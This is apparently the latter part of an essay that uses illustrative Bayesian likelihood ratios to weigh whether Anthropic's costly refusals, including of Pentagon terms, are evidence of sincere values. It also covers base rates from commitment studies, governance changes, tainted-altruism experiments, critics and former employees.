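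The cases differ most in how the expected cost compared with the expected reward. The ban on Chinese-owned customers probably cost Anthropic 4% to 6% of its revenue when it began, while refusing the Pentagon had an expected cost of 2% to 5%. But the ban also weakened possible competitors and helped Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic had less reason to expect that refusing the Pentagon would pay for itself, so that refusal is better evidence of its values, even though it may have cost a smaller share of revenue.

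Only Google's refusal is old enough to have a long record, and that record is discouraging. Someone judging Google in early 2019, about as long after its refusal as we are now after Anthropic's, would have seen it keep its word and withdraw from a $10 billion competition.

### A procedure

An outsider can go through the same steps with any refusal:

1. State the exact value in question. "Anthropic is ethical" is too vague to test. "Anthropic would give up a lot of money rather than supply Claude for mass surveillance of Americans" is specific enough.
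2. Estimate what the company expected to lose and gain on the day it decided, ignoring how things turned out.
3. Find out what other companies did when a customer offered them the same terms.
4. Look for private evidence, such as internal messages or decisions the company didn't expect anyone to discover.
5. Set the likelihood ratio and apply it to the starting odds.
6. Decide in advance which later conduct would raise or lower the estimate, and then watch for it.

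Steps 2 and 3 both estimate the probability that a profit-seeking company would have refused, step 2 from incentives and step 3 from how other companies behaved. If the two estimates differ, the observer has probably misjudged the stakes, or the other companies didn't face the same choice.

### The Pentagon refusal in numbers

Every percentage in this example is illustrative. Three of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accepted the Pentagon's terms or something similar. None refused, but it would be rash to conclude from three cases that a profit-seeking company never would. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a frequency from a few cases, adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary acceptance to the record:

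$$\frac{0+1}{3+2}=\frac{1}{5}$$

That gives a 20% chance that a profit-seeking company refuses. If 90% of sincere companies would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5. An observer who started at even odds should end at 4.5 to 1, which is an 82% probability that the company is sincere.

The 20% is very uncertain. Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every refusal rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, three acceptances still leave a one in ten chance that the true refusal rate is above 44%. The next table keeps the 90% for sincere companies and varies the other inputs.

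| Profit-seeking companies that would refuse | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 82% | 95% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The 90% is a guess too. Hegseth had threatened business worth billions of dollars, and some sincere companies would have given in. If only 60% of sincere companies would have held out, the ratio falls to 3, and an observer who started at 50% ends at 75%.

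OpenAI's claim that its own deal contained the same core safeguards makes the 20% figure less certain. If the claim is right, OpenAI never accepted the terms Anthropic refused, and the record contains only two acceptances. Laplace's rule then gives 25%, for a ratio of 3.6 and a result of 78%. OpenAI could even be counted as refusing, since it arguably insisted on the limits and got them. The rule then gives 40%, and the result is 69%. But if OpenAI's limits only restate existing law, OpenAI did accept what Anthropic refused, and the figure stays at 20%.

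The competitors' circumstances also differed from Anthropic's. Google signed two months after the government punished Anthropic, when refusing looked more dangerous than before. Anthropic had built its brand on caution and hired many people who cared about it, so even a profit-seeking company in its position would have had more to gain by refusing than xAI did. Both points suggest the right figure is above 20%.

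Private evidence needs its own ratio, calculated only among companies that have already refused in public. Suppose 80% of the sincere ones would have held the same line in private emails, as Amodei did with Michael, but only 50% of the profit-seeking ones would have, while the rest quietly settled for wording with no force. The ratio for the emails is then 1.6. Multiplying it by the earlier 4.5 gives 7.2, which raises the observer's probability that the company is sincere to 88%. If we use the less favourable assumption that two in five profit-seeking companies would refuse in public, the combined ratio is 3.6 and the probability is 78%.

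Later conduct can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose 10% of sincere companies and 50% of profit-seeking ones would accept the Pentagon's original terms within two years, once the publicity had faded. If Anthropic did so without winning new safeguards, an observer who had been 88% confident of its sincerity should drop to 59%. If it held out for the two years, the observer should rise only to 93%, having already expected it to hold out.

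### The advertising promise, and why the ratios don't multiply

The earlier estimates for Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude gave a ratio of 1.12. Someone might reasonably think that a larger share of profit-seeking companies would have kept quiet so they could sell ads later. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of profit-seeking ones would make the promise, the ratio is 1.5, and an observer who was 50% confident that the company is sincere becomes 60% confident. Even on these more generous figures, the promise is much weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal.

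Profit-seeking companies that refuse the Pentagon are probably more likely than other profit-seeking companies to renounce ads, because a company that has decided to sell itself as the responsible choice would do both for the same commercial reason. Multiplying 4.5 by 1.5, which gives 6.75 and takes the observer to 87%, would therefore probably overstate the evidence. In the extreme case, every profit-seeking company that refused the Pentagon would also have renounced ads. The promise would then not distinguish such a company from a sincere one, and the observer should stay at about 82%.

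The two refusals also concern different values. A company could care about surveillance but not about advertising. Even in principle, the ratios can be combined only to answer a broad question, such as whether the company gives up money for any ethical reason. Each refusal is weaker evidence for a broad claim like that than for a claim about the specific value involved.

### Where to start

A record of how often AI companies keep their word would be a better starting point than even odds. The closest thing to one is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which broke eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Each indicator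 counts for 3.3 points, so OpenAI satisfied one more than Anthropic, and Anthropic one more than Google. Differences this small are no reason to start with more confidence in one of these three companies than in another.

The study measured disclosure, so a company that kept a commitment without publishing anything about it scored zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. A company can have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The scoring was generous on other points. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

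Most of these commitments were also fairly inexpensive to keep. The 53% is therefore a rough base rate for how often companies can show that they kept inexpensive promises. The rate is presumably lower for promises that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An observer who started at 30% instead of 50% and used the ratio of 4.5 would reach 66% after the Pentagon refusal.

The study recommends that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their actions. Such reports would also help readers judge refusals, because the likelihood ratio similarly compares how likely a company would be to refuse with and without the values in question.

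### Four errors

Companies choose which refusals to publicise, so outsiders who ignore this selection will overrate the refusals they hear about. Suppose a company gets ten offers that conflict with some principle, and that a sincere company would refuse each with a probability of 90% and a profit-seeking one with a probability of 20%. The sincere company will almost certainly refuse at least one, but the profit-seeking company will also do so 89% of the time. If outsiders hear only about refusals, news of one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, whereas refusal of a particular offer chosen in advance would have a ratio of 4.5. This problem is smaller for the Pentagon dispute, because the offer itself was public and journalists reported which companies accepted. It is larger for the promise about ads, because outsiders don't know how many other promises Anthropic considered and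 decided not to make.

The same calculation should also include the deals a company accepts and the promises it breaks. Anthropic's decisions to hold back the first Claude, Mythos and its next training run had illustrative ratios of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Together they would move an observer from 50% to 80%. Including the ratio of 0.72 for dropping the pledge to pause lowers that to 75%. Both figures are too high, because the same wish to look cautious could explain all three delays, but counting only the delays adds a further error. Accepted deals are especially easy to overlook, because a company that signs an ordinary contract rarely issues a statement about the principle that might have led it to refuse.

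People also infer too much about a company's other values from evidence about one. Suppose an observer is 82% confident that a company would give up money to avoid surveillance work, and wants to know whether it would also do so to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. If 60% of companies with the first value have the second, and 40% of companies without the first have it, the observer's confidence in the second should be only about 56%, up from 50%. Two days before it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is good reason for this caution.

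Finally, old evidence becomes weaker when different people gain control. Anthropic's arrangements for its stock market listing make this unusually easy to examine. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and can remove the directors it elects. A single share, which the seven founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic also gives its other employees a class of stock with voting rights only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

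Outside shareholders therefore can't easily replace the people who refused the Pentagon, so that refusal should remain useful evidence for longer than it would at a company whose investors could remove its leaders. But it is evidence only about the founders and perhaps the staff. According to Fortune, founder control ends once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Power would then rest mainly with trustees whose part in the refusals, if any, isn't public. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might run the company honestly and still accept terms the founders would have refused.

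Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that control of Anthropic passes to people the observer knows nothing about. An observer who is 82% confident that the people running it today hold a certain value should be about 69% confident that whoever runs it in five years will hold the same value. Things other than formal control can also change. Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it adopted its weapons pledge and when it dropped it, but its employees had less leverage by the time it dropped the pledge.

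### How people judge mixed motives

Most people don't calculate likelihood ratios, and psychologists have found that people can judge good deeds harshly when the doer benefits. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) told some participants about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who worked there. Others read that she worked in a coffee shop and that he helped out there for the same reason. On a nine-point scale of morality, participants rated the man at the shelter 4.75 and the man at the coffee shop 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally.

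In another experiment, a businessman wanted publicity for his shops. Participants rated him 5.70 if he donated millions to charity to get it, and 6.34 if he spent the millions on advertising. Newman and Cain suspected that people were comparing the donor with a purely selfless one, but not considering that the advertiser could have given to charity. So they reminded some participants that the businessman could have made the other choice. Those participants rated the donor higher, at 6.53, than the advertiser, at 5.49.

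The original difference in that experiment was only borderline significant, but Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 Americans and found a larger difference. The donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, and the reminder again reversed the order. Participants also rated the donor as more deceptive than the advertiser (5.06 against 3.36). Some of the anger at companies that profit from their principles may come from people feeling tricked into admiring them.

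Newman and Cain also tested a real company, the clothing chain Gap, which had pledged half its profits from certain products to fighting disease. Participants who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality 7.12. Those also told that Gap kept the other half rated it 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 from people who had read nothing about the campaign. So mentioning the profit erased the moral credit Gap got for donating, and it left people liking Gap somewhat less than if they had never heard of the campaign.

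These experiments measured moral approval, which is different from an estimate of what someone values. Participants didn't have to infer the businessman's motive, because the story told them he wanted publicity. They may have been right that he wasn't generous but wrong to prefer the advertiser. Still, the reminder that reversed their ratings resembles step 3 of the procedure. A critic who compares Anthropic with an imaginary company that refuses and gains nothing will be disappointed. Comparing it with the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms is fairer and more informative.

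Reputation can also distort the judgement. Participants in *Moral contamination* rated small good deeds, such as holding a door open for an elderly woman, as less good when the person doing them had behaved worse in the past. A bad record is a sound reason to doubt someone's motives, and it belongs in the starting odds, but it gives little reason to think the deed itself was worse. People who distrust AI companies may be making the same mistake if they conclude that a refusal was wrong because of who made it.

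### Why a refusal that pays still counts

Some sceptics go further and give a refusal no weight once they learn that the company benefited. This is correct only if profit-seeking companies were as likely to refuse as sincere ones. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of profit-seeking ones would refuse, the ratio is 1.29, and an observer who was 50% confident that the company is sincere should still move to 56%. A sceptic who insists on a ratio of 1 for the Pentagon's terms has to believe that about 90% of profit-seeking companies would have refused them, and then explain why three competitors signed.

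The sceptic's rule would also undermine itself if everyone adopted it. If the public stopped rewarding refusals, profit-seeking companies would have much less reason to make them. The remaining refusals would come mostly from companies willing to accept the losses without that reward, so they would be strong evidence of those companies' values.

### The case for distrust

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay by an engineer who had recommended the company to others, compares Anthropic's promises with its valuation. The company made its pledge to pause when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. The writer doesn't claim that money caused the change, and he accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound. He objects that a company drops a commitment once it becomes a disadvantage, however sincere the people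 behind it are. He is just as doubtful about Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to slow down if its competitors verifiably do the same, because he thinks at least one of them never will.

The dates fit both a company with no principles and one whose principles are real but limited. A pause costs a company more as it grows, so if its leaders would give up $200 million for a principle, keeping it will eventually cost more than that. The dates also fit the critic's account less neatly than they seem to, because Anthropic had already added an exception for reckless competitors in October 2024, when it was far smaller. And the title's claim is hard to refute, because a critic can say of any promise a company keeps that the company could afford it. To test the claim, a critic would have to say beforehand how much money Anthropic would not give up to keep a promise. Someone who predicted in early February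 2026 that it would give in to a threat against billions of dollars of revenue would have been wrong.

Other critics, many of them in the AI safety community, say that early investors came away believing Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, that it lobbied to weaken a California safety bill while appearing to support strong oversight, and that it made an unannounced change to its scaling policy, removing a commitment to plan for a pause. Their best argument is that a company honestly learning about a hard problem should sometimes become stricter, but Anthropic's changes of mind kept making things easier for the company.

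How much convenient policy changes should lower an observer's confidence that a company is sincere depends on how competition affects sincere companies. Suppose Anthropic made five policy changes, all convenient. If a profit-seeking company's changes are convenient 95% of the time and a sincere one's only half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.04, which would lower an observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity from 50% to 4%. But a sincere company that fears losing to reckless competitors also has reason to relax its rules. If its changes are convenient 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.42 and the observer's confidence falls only to 30%. The critics also made their argument before November 2026, when Anthropic made two inconvenient changes by delaying a training run and moving staff from building models to safety work.

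### What former employees say

Former employees of a company know things that outsiders don't, and they have less reason to flatter it than current employees do. But they may not be free to speak. Anthropic used to have some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. In July 2024, after the practice became public, it said it would not enforce these agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. Silence from people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

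Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, about two weeks before it dropped its pledge and refused the Pentagon. In his published farewell letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues for "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He also wrote that the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He had described these pressures in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing the documents. The letter supports the view that many people at Anthropic hold the values it advertises. It also suggests that those values don't always decide what the company does.

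Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 got far more attention. His posts accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic after working at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

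The shares Coxon lost make his sincerity more credible, just as a costly refusal does for a company. Someone who wanted only money would have waited two months. A desire for attention could also explain why he didn't wait, and he got a great deal of it, though he could hardly have counted on 100 million readers.

His comments about Anthropic were milder than the headlines. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. An angry former employee would have had reason to leave out that he had seen no compromise, which makes the statement easier to believe, although four months is a short time in which to notice such things. He also insisted that people who build AI really do think it could kill everyone, and that their warnings are not a marketing stunt. Even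 if he is right, we don't know how much money anyone would give up because of those warnings.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A current employee takes some risk by agreeing with an attack on his employer. His reply is evidence that people at Anthropic can say unwelcome things in public, which makes it harder for the company to hide a broken promise. It is also an admission that good intentions haven't yet produced a solution.

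People who trust Anthropic mostly compare it with its competitors. It refused terms that others accepted and barred customers that others kept, and even a researcher who quit in protest hadn't seen it compromise safety. People who distrust it compare it with its own promises, several of which it has dropped or weakened. Which comparison to use depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT needs to know which supplier is more likely to keep its word about patients' data. A legislator deciding whether AI companies need binding rules needs to know whether Anthropic would stop if stopping meant losing to OpenAI, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is little help in answering that.
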